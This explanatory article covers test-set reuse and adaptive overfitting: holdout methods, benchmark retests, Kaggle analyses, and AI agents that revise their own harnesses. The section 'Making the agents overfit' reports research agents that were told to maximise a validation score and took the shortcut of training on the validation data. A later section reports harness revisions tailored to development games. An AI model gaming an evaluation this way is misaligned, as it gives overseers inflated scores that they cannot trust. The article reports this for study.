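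The formal version of this idea comes from differential privacy, a set of methods for publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any member. An algorithm is differentially private if replacing any one case in the data changes the probability of each possible output by at most a small factor. If the editor sees the test set only through such an algorithm, whatever the editor writes is also nearly independent of any one question. Bassily and colleagues proved that differentially private answers that are close to the scores on the sample are also close to the expected scores.

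Moritz Hardt and Jonathan Ullman, and later Thomas Steinke and Ullman, proved that under standard cryptographic assumptions no efficient algorithm can accurately answer more than about n² adaptive questions from n cases. Dwork and colleagues showed in 2014 that slower algorithms can answer far more, but their running time grows with the number of possible cases, which is about 10³⁰ when each case has 100 yes-or-no attributes.

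These hardness results show that no efficient method can guarantee accurate answers to every possible analyst beyond about n² questions. According to Dwork and colleagues' 2015 paper, the proofs use an adversary who knows the true distribution of the data and chooses questions to make the algorithm fail. An editor fixing rules about mattresses doesn't know that distribution and isn't trying to make the algorithm fail, so the results don't imply that an ordinary revision loop will go wrong at that point, or that it will be safe before it.

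### Limiting the number of possible messages

The main remedies all limit what the feedback reveals about the particular cases in the test set. They do nothing about evaluator bias.

The most general remedy is a bound on description length, meaning the length of the shortest code that could record all the feedback. Suppose that for any version fixed in advance, the chance of a misleading score is at most β. Dwork and colleagues proved that if the feedback can take at most M different values in total, and the analyst uses it to choose what to test next, then

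chance of a misleading score ≤ M × β

The proof adds up the chances for every version that some message could have led to. Feedback of b bits has 2ᵇ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the bound. This is another way of counting forking paths, but it requires only the number of possible messages, not a guess about what the analyst would have done on other data.

If the retailer's editor learns only "pass" or "fail" after each version, the number of possibilities doubles with each revision, from one for version 1 to 2⁴⁹ for version 50. Across all 50 rounds, that makes about 10¹⁵ possible versions. Covering them all with the usual correction takes about 7,700 cases, far fewer than the 76,000 for fresh sets, because the cases needed grow only with the logarithm of the number of possible versions.

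The same calculation for other kinds of feedback, still with 50 versions, an error of 5 points and a 5% chance of failure, gives these figures:

| What the editor learns after each version | Cases that are enough |
|---|---|
| Nothing until all 50 are written | 1,520 |
| Pass or fail, stopping at the first pass | 1,520 |
| Pass or fail, stopping at the third pass | 2,700 |
| Pass or fail, with no limit on passes | 7,700 |
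| Score rounded to the nearest 5 points | 30,600 |
| Exact number of right answers | 115,000 |
| List of failed questions | No number is enough |

When the feedback is exact scores, the bound gives a worse result than using fresh questions every round. It gives no guarantee when the feedback is a list of failures, because each added question doubles the number of possible lists. That adds 0.69 to the logarithm the bound has to cover, while the question adds only 0.005 to the term that offsets it, at an error of 5 points. An editor who reads the failures may still write excellent rules, but this theorem doesn't justify trusting the score on those questions.

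Stopping at the first pass carries no more risk of a false pass than testing a fixed list of versions. Every version before the last one failed, so the editor could in principle have written all 50 in advance by pretending that each had failed. Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018) use this fact in *The Generic Holdout* to design a method for scientists. A researcher explores one part of the data freely and checks hypotheses against a hidden part, which returns only "true" or "false". The hidden part can reject a number of false hypotheses exponential in its size, provided the researcher stops once a few have passed. A strict acceptance rule such as PACE would suit this limit on passes because it accepts so few candidates.

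Nakkiran and Błasiok present their method as an alternative to preregistration, which requires scientists to commit to their hypotheses and methods before collecting data. Preregistration keeps the list of hypotheses fixed but prevents researchers from exploring the data for ideas. With Nakkiran and Błasiok's method, a journal could keep the hidden data and answer each submission with one bit. A researcher who also wants to report the strength of an effect would need another holdout set.

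The description-length bound needs only the assumption about where the data come from that was already used for a single version, plus the assumption that the analyst learns about the hidden cases only through the feedback. If a colleague mentions that "two of the mattress questions failed", the second assumption no longer holds, and the log will contain no record of why. Randomness in the editor's choices doesn't invalidate the bound if it is unrelated to the hidden questions.

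Coarse feedback makes it harder to see why a version failed. The system designed by Hubis and colleagues therefore lets developers read the validation set freely and keeps a separate, encrypted test set. After each version, it reports only which of a few ranges contains the gap between the validation score and the test score. For ten versions with an error of 1 point and a 1% chance of failure, using five ranges reduces the number of fresh cases needed from 380,000 to 108,000. A variant reports only the worst gap so far. Because that figure can only rise, fewer sequences of reports are possible. In an example with eight versions, the variant needed 50,000 labelled cases instead of 80,000.

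Developers have to choose at the start how many versions they will test. After testing that many, the system requests a new test set and can release the old one to them for development. This works for a retailer with a steady supply of customer questions, but not where cases are rare. Hubis and colleagues acknowledge that drawing new cases on demand is often impossible in medicine. They also assume that the source of the cases doesn't change over time.

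### The Ladder: reporting only clear improvements

In a competition, participants mostly want to know their best score so far. Blum and Hardt's Ladder algorithm reports a new score only if it beats the previous best by more than a set amount. Otherwise, the algorithm repeats the previous best.

Suppose the retailer uses a step of 5 points and the incumbent's reported score is 70%. If a candidate scores 73% on the questions, the Ladder still reports 70%. A candidate that scores 76% beats 70% by more than the step, so the Ladder rounds its score to 75% and reports that. The next candidate must score above 80% to change the reported score. The editor never learns whether a rejected candidate was slightly better than the incumbent or much worse.

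With 5-point steps, the reported score can rise only about 20 times, however many versions the editor submits. To record the whole history, it is enough to note the rounds in which the score rose and the new value each time. The number of possible histories therefore grows slowly with the number of submissions, and the description-length argument applies. The resulting error is at most of the order of

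(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

for k submissions and n cases. Exact scores can be wrong by an amount of the order of √(k/n), as the majority vote shows. So the Ladder's error grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions.

The guarantee suits long competitions better than short revision loops. With 5-point steps and another 5 points allowed for sampling error, Blum and Hardt's formula requires about 37,000 cases for 50 submissions and about 81,000 for a million. A retailer with 50 versions would do better with plain pass-or-fail feedback, but an organiser who can't predict how often people will submit can cover many more submissions with relatively few extra cases.

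The Ladder accepts submissions indefinitely, but once nobody can beat the best score by a full step, it returns the same number every time. Small real improvements then don't change the score, and an organiser who wants to detect them has to collect more cases. Halving the error takes about eight times as many cases, compared with four times as many for a single ordinary score. In *Climbing a shaky ladder*, Hardt (2017) reduced the factor of eight to about 5.7 with a randomised version and showed that any further improvement would mean progress on the general problem of answering adaptive questions, where researchers had been stuck for years.

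The Ladder avoids the n² barrier because it doesn't have to score every submission accurately. *Climbing a shaky ladder* points out that developers often don't need an accurate score for every submission, for example when tuning hyperparameters or deciding when to stop training. The protection assumes that each participant has one account. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of cases needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds, because the Ladder runs separately for each account.

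Choosing the step in advance is hard, so Blum and Hardt also designed a version that sets it automatically. It requires a gain of more than one standard error of the difference between the two submissions, which corresponds to a significance level of about 0.15. They describe this test as mainly heuristic, because its usual justification fails for adaptive submissions. In the coin-toss simulation, its error was still no larger than one would expect from the luckiest of that many random sheets.

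They also replayed 1,785 submissions by 200 teams to a Kaggle competition on photo quality. The Ladder produced almost the same rankings as Kaggle's own method, and only places 6 and 8 changed in the final top ten. This is evidence that the Ladder does little harm to honest participants. It can't show that the Ladder prevents overfitting in practice, because there was very little overfitting in this competition.

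### Thresholdout: a holdout that answers only when needed

Thresholdout, introduced in Dwork and colleagues' 2015 paper, gives the analyst a numerical score for every version. It uses a training set that the analyst can study freely and a holdout that only the algorithm can read. For the retailer, the training set would be the 200 questions whose results the editor reads. Each time the editor submits a version, the algorithm does the following:

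1. It scores the version on both sets.
2. It compares the difference between the two scores with a threshold, such as 4 points, after adding random noise to the threshold.
3. If the difference is below the noisy threshold, it returns the score on the training set.
4. If the difference is above it, it returns the holdout score plus random noise, and reduces the remaining budget by one.

Suppose a version scores 82% on the editor's questions and 80% on the holdout. The editor gets back 82% and learns only that the holdout score is close to it. After a few more edits, the scores are 88% and 79%. The editor now gets back about 80%, a warning that the last edits fitted the editor's questions. Without noise in the threshold, a single holdout question could decide which score the editor gets back when the gap between the two scores is right at the threshold.

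Most of the time the editor learns almost nothing about the holdout, so most submissions do little to make it less reliable. The holdout can check a number of versions exponential in its size, as long as the number that overfit stays well below the square of its size. In the simulation with 10,000 useless variables, Thresholdout's reported accuracy stayed within about 4 points of the true 50%. In a second simulation, 20 of the variables had a weak but real relation to the outcome, and the analyst still found a good classifier.

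The guarantee assumes that the holdout cases are independent draws from one source and that the score is an average of values between 0 and 1. It also assumes that the analyst sees the holdout only through Thresholdout. When the budget reaches zero, Thresholdout stops returning results, and the analyst needs a new holdout to continue.

The budget can run out quickly. Nakkiran and Błasiok object that an analyst who explores freely will propose many overfitted hypotheses, each of which uses up some of it. In their own method, only hypotheses that pass use up the budget. That seems to suit a revision loop better when most candidates are worthless, although the editor then sees only pass or fail, not scores. SparseValidate, another algorithm in Dwork and colleagues' paper, also gives only a pass or fail answer, but its budget limits the number of failed checks, so it suits an analyst whose versions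 rarely overfit.

Small sets also waste Thresholdout's budget. If both of the retailer's sets had 200 questions, the two scores of a version with 70% accuracy would differ by more than 4 points about 38% of the time from sampling error alone.

The retailer needs many more cases if it wants the proven guarantee. For 50 versions, an error of 5 points and a 5% chance of failure, the theorem requires about 5.1 million holdout cases for every overfitted version in the budget. At this accuracy, the method needs fewer cases than fresh sets only if the editor tests more than about 3,000 versions for each one that overfits. Dwork and colleagues did not intend the proof's settings for direct use, and their simulations worked with much looser ones. A retailer that used looser settings would be relying on those simulations. For 50 versions, it could instead get a proven guarantee with 7,700 hidden questions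 and a pass-or-fail answer.

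## Why much-reused benchmarks often stay informative

Participants in Kaggle's Allstate Purchase Prediction Challenge made 24,532 submissions, all scored on the same 59,657 cases. Suppose that many answer sheets were filled in by coin toss on a two-answer test of the same size. Reversing every sheet that scored below 50% and then taking the majority vote would give a score of about 70%, although the true accuracy would be 50%. But among the top tenth of real submissions, the reported scores were only about 1 point too high. Scores on several benchmarks, the shared test sets that researchers use to compare models, have also been much more reliable than the worst case would suggest.

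### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for two image benchmarks that researchers had reused for almost a decade. CIFAR-10 has small images in ten categories, and ImageNet has photographs in 1,000. The team drew new images from the original sources and repeated the original selection and labelling steps as closely as it could. This produced 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. The team then ran old and new models on both the original and the new images. These four are typical:

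| Benchmark | Model | Original images | New images | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | cuda-convnet (older) | 88.5% | 77.5% | 11.0 points |
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment (newer) | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 points |
| ImageNet | AlexNet (older) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 points |
| ImageNet | NASNet-A Large (newer) | 82.5% | 72.2% | 10.3 points |

Every model lost accuracy on the new images, but the ranking hardly changed, and the newer models lost less than the older ones. If researchers had been fitting their models to the original images, the newer models should have lost the most, because they came after more rounds of tuning on those images. The newer CIFAR-10 model's lead over the older one grew from 9.9 points to 18.0, and on ImageNet the lead grew from 26.0 points to 28.2. Across all the models, each extra point on the original images went with about 1.7 extra points on the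 new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images.

The growing leads don't necessarily mean that newer models are more robust, because harder images could produce the same pattern. Recht and colleagues illustrate this with a simple formula, which they don't claim is the true explanation. Each model has a skill s, and the difficulty of the images follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Then

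accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. If the new images are harder on average but equally varied, the value in the outer brackets falls by the same amount for every model. For both CIFAR-10 models in the table, the published accuracies imply a fall of about 0.45. So a single increase in difficulty explains the 11-point drop and the 2.9-point drop, with no sign of extra overfitting in the newer model.

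On ImageNet, the implied fall is 0.31 for AlexNet and 0.35 for NASNet-A. The difference corresponds to about 1 point of accuracy. Slight overfitting could explain it, but so could sampling error or a wider spread of difficulty among the new images.

### Why a lower score is not proof of overfitting

Recht and colleagues split each drop into three parts, which in terms of accuracy are:

old score − new score = overfitting to the old cases + difference between the sources + sampling error in the new score

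The difference between the sources can explain drops of 11 to 14 points, whereas sampling error can't, because with 10,000 new ImageNet images it is only about 1 point either way. The team made three versions of the new ImageNet set from the same pool of Flickr photographs, all with labels checked by hand. In the version used above, an average of 73% of the workers who saw an image had picked it as an example of its category. In the other two versions, the figures were 85% and 93%. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original images in the first version, 3.2 points lower in the second and 2.1 points higher in the third. The way the images were selected, which most researchers would treat as a detail of data cleaning, therefore moved accuracy by about 14 points, with no change in how much anyone had tuned the models.

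The retailer could make the same mistake. If it collects its new questions in December, when more customers ask about late deliveries, its knowledge base could score 5 points lower on them even without overfitting. The retailer would learn more by testing several old versions on the December questions too. If version 3 also loses 5 points, the editor's later revisions probably didn't cause the drop.

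As Recht and colleagues acknowledge, this comparison can't detect overfitting if reusing the test set inflated every model's score by about the same amount. The ranking would stay the same, and newer models' scores would drop no more than older models' scores. Only new cases from exactly the same source could reveal that kind of overfitting.

A lower score on a new test set can also come from contamination, in which test cases or their answers get into the model's training data. Adaptive reuse can cause overfitting even when developers see only the scores. Limiting feedback helps against adaptive reuse, but not when a model has memorised the answers.

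### What happened in 120 Kaggle competitions

Kaggle competitions avoid the problem of finding new cases from the same source, because the site usually splits a competition's test set at random into two parts. The public part supplies the scores during the competition, and the private part decides the winner at the end. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

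They looked most closely at the 34 competitions scored by accuracy. In all but one, public and private scores rose together and were nearly equal. For most competitions, the average difference was under 2 points and as likely to be negative as positive, which is what chance would produce. Of the five competitions with larger gaps, one had a public part that differed systematically from the private part, another used brain recordings from only seven people, and the other three had a public or private part with 90 to 209 cases.

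Roelofs and colleagues don't count these five as examples of adaptive overfitting, partly because the gap shrank among the very best submissions. That judgement is reasonable for typical competitions, but small tests are the ones most like the retailer's. With 209 cases in each part, a model with 70% accuracy would typically score about 4.5 percentage points differently on the two parts by chance. They also note that a small test makes it easier for participants to work out which cases are public and then overfit to them. They suggest 10,000 cases as a reasonable minimum, but say a reliable recommendation would need a broader study.

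The top 10% of submissions showed more signs of overfitting, though the effect was usually less than 1 point. Some of this would appear even without adaptive reuse, because picking submissions by their public scores causes selection bias. The researchers also calculated how often a random split would produce gaps as large as the observed ones. In the four largest competitions, large gaps were mostly more common than chance predicted, especially among the top submissions. However, the calculation treated every submission as if it had its own random split. The submissions actually shared a split, so similar ones tend to have large gaps together.

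Kaggle participants also know that cases they have never been scored on will decide the prize, so they have a reason to be careful: they risk losing if they overfit the public scores. An editor who keeps every edit that scores higher on the same 200 questions often lacks this reason, because there is no final test on new questions.

### Explanations for the missing overfitting

Blum and Hardt suggested that researchers protect themselves from overfitting unintentionally. If they build only on clear improvements over the previous best result, they use scores much as the Ladder algorithm does. Researchers have proposed at least four other explanations.

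A much-reused benchmark can stay informative because the models tested on it are often similar. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared pairs of models from a set of 66 ImageNet models. On average, both models were right or both were wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if they made mistakes independently. Similar models share most of the chance error in their scores, so testing another one adds little risk of a misleading score. For models fixed in advance, the standard calculation allows about 257,000 of them on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images before the chance that any score is off by more than 1 percentage point reaches 5%. Accounting for similarity allows about four times as many.

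If similarity between models explains why benchmarks stay informative, overfitting should be greater when a loop tests very different candidates. Similarity reduces ordinary selection bias moderately. For example, models with 76% accuracy that agree on 85% of cases have errors with a correlation of about 0.6, which reduces the bias by about a third. For adaptive choices, the mathematical argument also requires similarity among all the models that researchers would have built if earlier scores had been different, which can't be established from the 66 models they did build.

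Feldman, Frostig and Hardt argued in 2019 that tests with many answer classes are harder to overfit. Learning that an answer is wrong reveals the right one on a yes-or-no question, but leaves 999 possibilities when there are 1,000 categories. Overfitting should therefore be worse on two-answer tests, and Schneider and colleagues say their results on hyperparameter tuning are consistent with this. But the number of classes can't be the whole explanation. Of the 120 Kaggle competitions, 40 used AUC, a measure normally applied to two-class problems, and most of those also showed little sign of overfitting.

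Zrnic and Hardt (2019) proved better guarantees against overfitting for analysts whose behaviour meets certain natural conditions. One such analyst, as Mania and colleagues describe it, can't make arbitrary use of results from long ago. The majority-vote attack needs all 200 earlier scores at once, and few people work that way. If forgetting protects human researchers, a program that logs every result and can combine them all has less protection.

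*Rip van Winkle's Razor* estimates overfitting from the length of the description that an expert would need to rebuild a model. The expert knows the field but nothing that could have leaked from the test set through its reuse. If a few lines are enough, they can't contain much information about particular test cases. On this view, a gain is probably real if one sentence can explain it, and suspect if it depends on thousands of specific details.

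These explanations are compatible, and Mania and colleagues expect the full answer to combine several of them. The retests alone can't show how much each one contributes, because all the explanations predict little overfitting on benchmarks like ImageNet.

### More criteria weaken the Ladder explanation

The Ladder explanation assumes that everyone follows a single ranking. Many language model benchmarks now report a separate score for each task, and users can weight the tasks as they like, so a model that isn't the best overall may still be the best for some users. Allouah and Duchi (2026) proved in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that allowing many rankings can remove most of the protection against overfitting. For k submissions, the number of test cases needed in the worst case grows with log k if the number of criteria is fixed, but with √k if the number of criteria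 grows in proportion to log k.

They also attacked stored results from four language-model benchmarks with five to ten criteria each. Each submission was a "router", which randomly sent each test question to one of two existing language models. The attacker then combined the routers by majority vote, much as in the coin-toss example. They tested two forms of feedback. In the first, the attacker saw a result only when it set a new overall record. In the second, the attacker saw the task scores of any router that no earlier submission had matched or beaten on every task.

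Averaged over the four benchmarks, the final router ranked first on the reused questions but not on new ones in 49% of trials with only overall records, and in 95% with task scores. On HELM Lite, the rate rose from 0.8% to 99.2%. The attacks used 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on the others, and real model developers would not submit random routers. Allouah and Duchi do not establish how often the problem occurs in ordinary development. The result gives the retailer a reason to be careful with reports that break the score down by delivery, returns, repairs and payment.

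### Research agents and 32-word recipes

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) ran the most direct test of the short-description explanation in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*. They used AI agents because, unlike a human researcher, an agent can start again with no memory of earlier results. The agents, all instances of Claude Opus, worked on eight datasets covering census records, synthetic gene data, film reviews, two image-classification tasks, image generation, language modelling, and predicting which answers people prefer.

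The experiment had three steps:

1. An explorer agent repeatedly edited a training script, trained a model and received its score on validation data that the agent couldn't read. It did this for up to several hundred rounds.
2. A second agent read the explorer's log and described the strategy behind each new best score in at most 64 tokens, and again in at most 32. (A token is a word or part of a word.)
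3. A fresh reproducer agent received only that description and the training data, and trained its own model without any search.

One description, for CIFAR-10, named a standard type of network and gave its layer sizes, learning rate and batch size.

The explorers set 41 new best scores. With either limit, the reproducers beat or came within 5% of the explorer's score on 38 of them. Two of the three failures were on ImageNet and one was on CIFAR-10. In a separate test on language modelling, a strategy with about 30 non-default choices still worked when compressed to 16 tokens, but not when compressed to 8. The explorers' scores on holdout data also stayed close to their validation scores on all eight datasets.

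The 5% margin is generous for some tasks. On the film reviews and the census data, reproducers with a blank description averaged 91.1% and 79.2% on the holdout. The best explorers in a companion experiment on the same tasks reached about 94.3% and 81.9%, so the blank-description models would have passed too. The gene data are stronger evidence because a blank description gave only 61.8%, compared with 74.9% for the companion explorer, and the short descriptions passed at all four checkpoints.

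In the companion experiment, the explorer was told only whether each model had beaten the previous best, which is one bit per model. On all eight datasets, these explorers did as well on the holdout as those given exact scores, or slightly better. One bit was probably enough because they were choosing between strategies that differed greatly in quality. An editor whose typical edit changes accuracy by 1 point would learn much less from the same bit.

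One-bit feedback also gives a guarantee for the explorer's own models. Bertran and colleagues decided in advance to allow at most 50 submissions and seven improvements. The first submission always counts as an improvement, so the j-th improvement can follow at most N different histories of feedback, where N is the number of ways to place the other j − 1 improvements among the remaining 49 submissions. The usual correction for multiple tests, with the 5% chance of failure divided equally among the seven improvements, gives

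largest error = √(ln(2N / (0.05/7)) / (2n))

For 5,000 cases, the formula gives a margin of 2.4 points at the first improvement (N = 1) and 4.7 points at the seventh (N of about 14 million). A tighter calculation for classification tasks reduced the widest margin to about 2.5 points, and the observed gaps between validation and holdout scores were at most 1.9 points. For the retailer's 200 questions, the margin is 11.9 points at the first improvement and 23.5 at the seventh.

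The short recipes have a much weaker formal guarantee. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 32-token description and 5,000 cases, the bound allows an error of about 20 points. Bertran and colleagues call it loose because it treats every string of tokens as equally likely, while real recipes use a small set of familiar terms. The bound also applies to the reproducer's model, not the explorer's.

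Large validation sets alone may explain much of the result. If an explorer tested 300 CIFAR-10 models, each with a true accuracy of 94%, on 5,000 images, the best model's score would be inflated by only about 1 percentage point. The experiment shows that the strategies had short descriptions, but not that this prevented overfitting.

A further complication is that a reproducer needs prior knowledge to understand a phrase such as "VGG-style network", and that knowledge comes from years of published research, some of which used the same benchmark. Bertran and colleagues made the validation and holdout sets for CIFAR-10 by splitting the standard test images in half. If the field's favourite recipes already fit those images unusually well, both halves would give inflated scores, and comparing them would not reveal the inflation. The same is true if Claude memorised test images or labels during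 its original training. Bertran and colleagues argue that memorisation is unlikely because the agents improved gradually and very short descriptions failed, but they agree that only newly collected data would address the concern directly. The synthetic gene data are the least exposed to this problem.

### Making the agents overfit

A test for overfitting should detect it when it is present. Bertran and colleagues therefore let explorer agents read the validation cases and told them that their only goal was to maximise the validation score. For some tasks they also used much smaller validation sets or added wrong labels. The agents soon found the obvious shortcut of training on the validation data.

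At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the holdout score. The researchers then gave fresh reproducers a description of up to 128 tokens, and flagged a checkpoint if the explorer's validation score was more than 5% better than the reproducer's. This test flagged all 38 overfitted checkpoints and 6 of the other 64.

The result confirms that gains from training on the validation data disappear when another agent works without them. This is an easy case, because the method depends on files the reproducer doesn't have. The experiment provides little evidence about subtler overfitting, such as a 3-point gain built up from hundreds of exact scores, which would fall below both thresholds.

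A flag is also weaker evidence of overfitting when overfitting is rare. In this experiment, 38 of 44 flags were correct. If only 1 checkpoint in 100 were overfitted and the error rates stayed the same, about 1 flag in 10 would be correct. A strategy can fail to fit into a short description simply because it is complicated, as three of the checkpoints in the main experiment suggest.

### Rules that fix one question each

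The successful strategies in these studies are general. A better learning rate, for example, affects the model's answers to every image, and the description of that setting stays the same length however many images the test contains. A knowledge base, however, can gain a new exception for every failed question.

Suppose the retailer's first version gets 124 of the 200 questions right, or 62%. The editor reads the failures and adds 40 exceptions, each fixing one failure, so the score rises to 82%. If each exception is correct but fixes only 1 in 1,000 new questions, accuracy on new questions rises by 4 points, to 66%, and the score on the old ones is 16 points too high. If five general rules had fixed eight of those failures each, each rule would probably help with about 4% of new questions, and most of the gain would carry over to new questions.

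None of the four explanations offers much protection against the 40 exceptions. Successive versions are very similar, but their small differences all favour the test. The number of possible answers doesn't matter when the editor can read the reference answer. A poor memory doesn't matter either, because the rules preserve what the editor learned. The description is also long, since the exceptions take 600 tokens at 15 tokens each. At that length, the bound that Bertran and colleagues use for recipes would require about 1.4 million questions to guarantee an error of at most 5 points, compared with 77,000 for a 32-token recipe. The bound is loose, so the true requirement may be much lower, but 200 questions are far too few for this argument to apply.

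A modified reproduction test could still be useful to the retailer. A second editor would receive the company's terms and a short summary of the first editor's approach, such as "add every returns condition that the rules omit", but none of the test questions. This editor would write the mattress rule again, because it is in the terms, but would not reproduce a rule that the first editor wrote to match a mistaken reference answer. The second editor would also miss some correct rules, such as one based on a courier's unwritten habit of refusing large parcels, so someone would have to check each rule the second editor missed before deleting it.

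## What happens when AI agents revise their own prompts, memory and code

The furniture retailer could give the editor's job to an AI agent, a language model that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps. The agent would read the failed questions, rewrite the rules and run the test again. It could also rewrite its own instructions for the next round. In 2026, several research groups let agents do this and withheld some tasks from them to see how much of the gain carried over to those tasks.

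### What changes while the weights stay fixed

In these loops, the model's weights, the numbers set in training, stay fixed, and the agent edits the text and code around the model. The instructions are the easiest part to edit. The agent can also keep a file of lessons from earlier tasks and load it at the start of later ones. The largest part is the program that runs the model. It passes observations to the model, offers it tools, stores what happened, retries after errors and limits spending. The instructions, stored lessons and program together make up the harness.

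A change of harness can move a score a long way. Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, cite two results for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on the public puzzle games of a benchmark called ARC-AGI-3. It scored 38.3 out of 100 in a simple harness and 100 in one that people had helped to develop. (Those people had used all the public games to choose between designs, so the 100 is not a holdout score.)

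In the formula for the revision loop, h(t) is now the harness and U is the agent that edits it. Some agents also edit the prompts and tools they use for editing, so U changes between rounds too.

### Choosing a version and tailoring a version

*Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual loop, in which a language model reads the records of earlier attempts and writes new versions of the harness. The loop runs each version on the same set of search tasks and keeps the one with the highest score at the end. This process can overfit to the evaluator.

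Choosing the version with the highest score causes selection bias, even if nobody wrote the versions with the tasks in mind. An agent can also overfit without choosing by score, if it reads the failures and tailors a version to them. For example, the retailer's 40 exceptions would have inflated the score on the 200 questions even if the editor had never looked at the total. Neither PACE nor the second run that Zhang and colleagues recommend for AutoLR would detect this, because a version with rules written for particular questions does better on those questions every time.

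### Twenty-seven harnesses, each revised twice

Lehmann and Vahdati ran an experiment in which they did not use scores to choose the next version. They used ARC-AGI-3, where the player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and a few possible actions, and has to work out the rules and goal by playing. A finished level earns about 100 × (human actions / agent actions)² points, so an agent that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25 points. Unfinished levels earn nothing, and later levels count for more. Each game is scored from 0 to 100.

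Each run had four steps:

1. A model wrote a complete harness, with no human guidance on its design. The harness had to work on two games, but any score was good enough.
2. The same model played five development games through this harness. It then received the harness code with the records of play, the scores and the costs.
3. The model rewrote the harness, played the five games again, and rewrote the harness a second time.
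4. The researchers ran all three versions on the five development games and on twenty held-out games, whose results the model never saw.

Lehmann and Vahdati tested nine combinations of model and reasoning effort, with three runs of each. This produced 27 lineages, 81 versions and 2,025 game evaluations, and model use cost at least $18,129. Each revision replaced the previous version, whatever its score. The model could leave the code unchanged, but it never did.

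On the development games, the average score started at 26.13 and rose by 8.42 points over the two revisions. On the held-out games, it started at 24.54 and rose by 2.80 points, with a 95% interval from −1.44 to 7.35. Lehmann and Vahdati call the difference between these gains the harness adaptation gap:

adaptation gap = gain on development games − gain on held-out games = 8.42 − 2.80 = 5.62 points

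The 95% interval for the gap runs from 1.78 to 9.77. Ordinary selection bias can't explain the gap, because nobody picked the final versions for their scores. The obvious explanation is that the final versions were tailored to the five games.

The held-out result is less clear than the gap. Held-out scores rose in 15 lineages and fell in 12. Nine lineages gained more than 5 points, three lost more than 5, and the other 15 changed by less. With 27 lineages, the experiment could reliably detect only an average change of about 6.5 points or more, so it can't rule out a useful average improvement. Three of the nine combinations scored close to zero throughout, so their scores could barely fall. Without them, the average held-out gain is 4.82 points and the gap is 8.52.

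### Sound diagnoses with uneven results

Careless revision doesn't explain these results, at least by the available measures. In all 54 revisions, the model inspected evidence about particular games before editing, and the final edit addressed at least one problem that this evidence supported. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, labelled the revisions on both points in two separate passes without seeing the outcomes, and nobody compared its labels with human judgements. Every revised harness also passed its operational checks. Since all the revisions got the same results on these measures, the measures can't explain why some revisions raised the held-out score by more than 20 points and others lowered it by as much.

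One successful revision addressed an obvious fault in the harness, which had stopped in three development games because of its own limit of 100 decisions. The model raised the limit to 120, added a memory of finished levels and improved the description of objects and animations. The held-out score rose from 29.24 to 53.56 at almost the same cost. In another lineage, the model replaced a continuous conversation with separate calls that carried only a short notebook. Over two revisions, the held-out score fell from 43.95 to 21.99, while the cost per game fell from $31.39 to $7.18.

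The second case may be partly a deliberate trade-off, because the models were instructed to aim mainly for a high score but also to spend economically. Still, lower cost was a poor sign of progress. Only five of the 18 lineages that became cheaper gained more than 5 points on the held-out games.

An agent can diagnose a failure correctly and still repair it badly, and a good repair can break something else. *VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) counted both problems in 18 runs in which agents revised a model's harness, usually for fixing software bugs. With each edit, the revising agent named the failed training tasks it expected to fix, but only one in ten of those tasks passed in the next training run. On separate validation tasks, the edits fixed 148 and broke 134, counting only changes that also appeared on a rerun.

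In the same study, some agents could also revise their own prompts and tools. These agents learned to check whether an edit broke anything before submitting it. In 34 of their 81 trials of draft edits, they included a task that the current harness already solved, compared with 2 of 89 for agents that couldn't revise their own methods. An editor at the retailer could do the same by rerunning some questions that already get the right answer, since testing only the mattress question can't show which other answers the new rule breaks.

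### What five games can show

Agents play differently from run to run, so some of the score changes in Lehmann and Vahdati's experiment are noise. When they ran one unchanged harness ten times on the twenty held-out games, its scores ranged from 43.4 to 55.4, with a standard deviation of 4.0 points. On a single game, the typical standard deviation was about 19 points. An average over five games would therefore vary by about 8 points between runs of this harness, nearly as much as the average gain on the development games.

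Averaging over 27 lineages removes much of this noise from the overall result, but most lineages had only one evaluation per version. Lehmann and Vahdati repeated the comparison for three lineages. One again showed a gain, originally about 31 points, and another again showed a loss, originally about 17. The third had a change near zero, which remained unresolved. So some revisions do harm performance, but several of the 12 declines may be due to chance.

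The small number of games is harder to deal with. The interval for the adaptation gap accounts for differences between lineages but treats the 25 games as fixed. Some games may have more room for improvement than others, even if their starting scores are similar. Average changes on the held-out games ranged from a loss of 15.03 points to a gain of 20.44. Leaving out the development game with the largest gain cuts the gap from 5.62 to 3.02.

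An earlier project picked the five development games at random, so the gap can be compared with the gaps that other random picks would give. A rough calculation from the published changes for each game suggests that, if seeing a game's results made no difference, about 7% of random picks would still produce a gap at least as large in the same direction. The gap is decent evidence of tailoring, but much weaker than the interval of 1.78 to 9.77 suggests. Repeating the experiment with five different development games would be more informative than further runs with the same five.

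### Keeping the old version

Lehmann and Vahdati also asked what would have happened if someone had saved all three versions and used the one with the highest development score.

| Version used | Average held-out score | Gain over first version | Lineages better / worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first | 24.54 | 0 | none |
| Always the second revision | 27.34 | 2.80 | 15 / 12 |
| Highest development score | 29.06 | 4.53 | 13 / 5 |
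| Highest held-out score (hindsight) | 30.66 | 6.13 | 18 / 0 |

The gain was 4.53 points (95% interval 0.81 to 8.68). The rule kept the first version in nine lineages, including the one that cut its costs so sharply, because that lineage's development score had also fallen.

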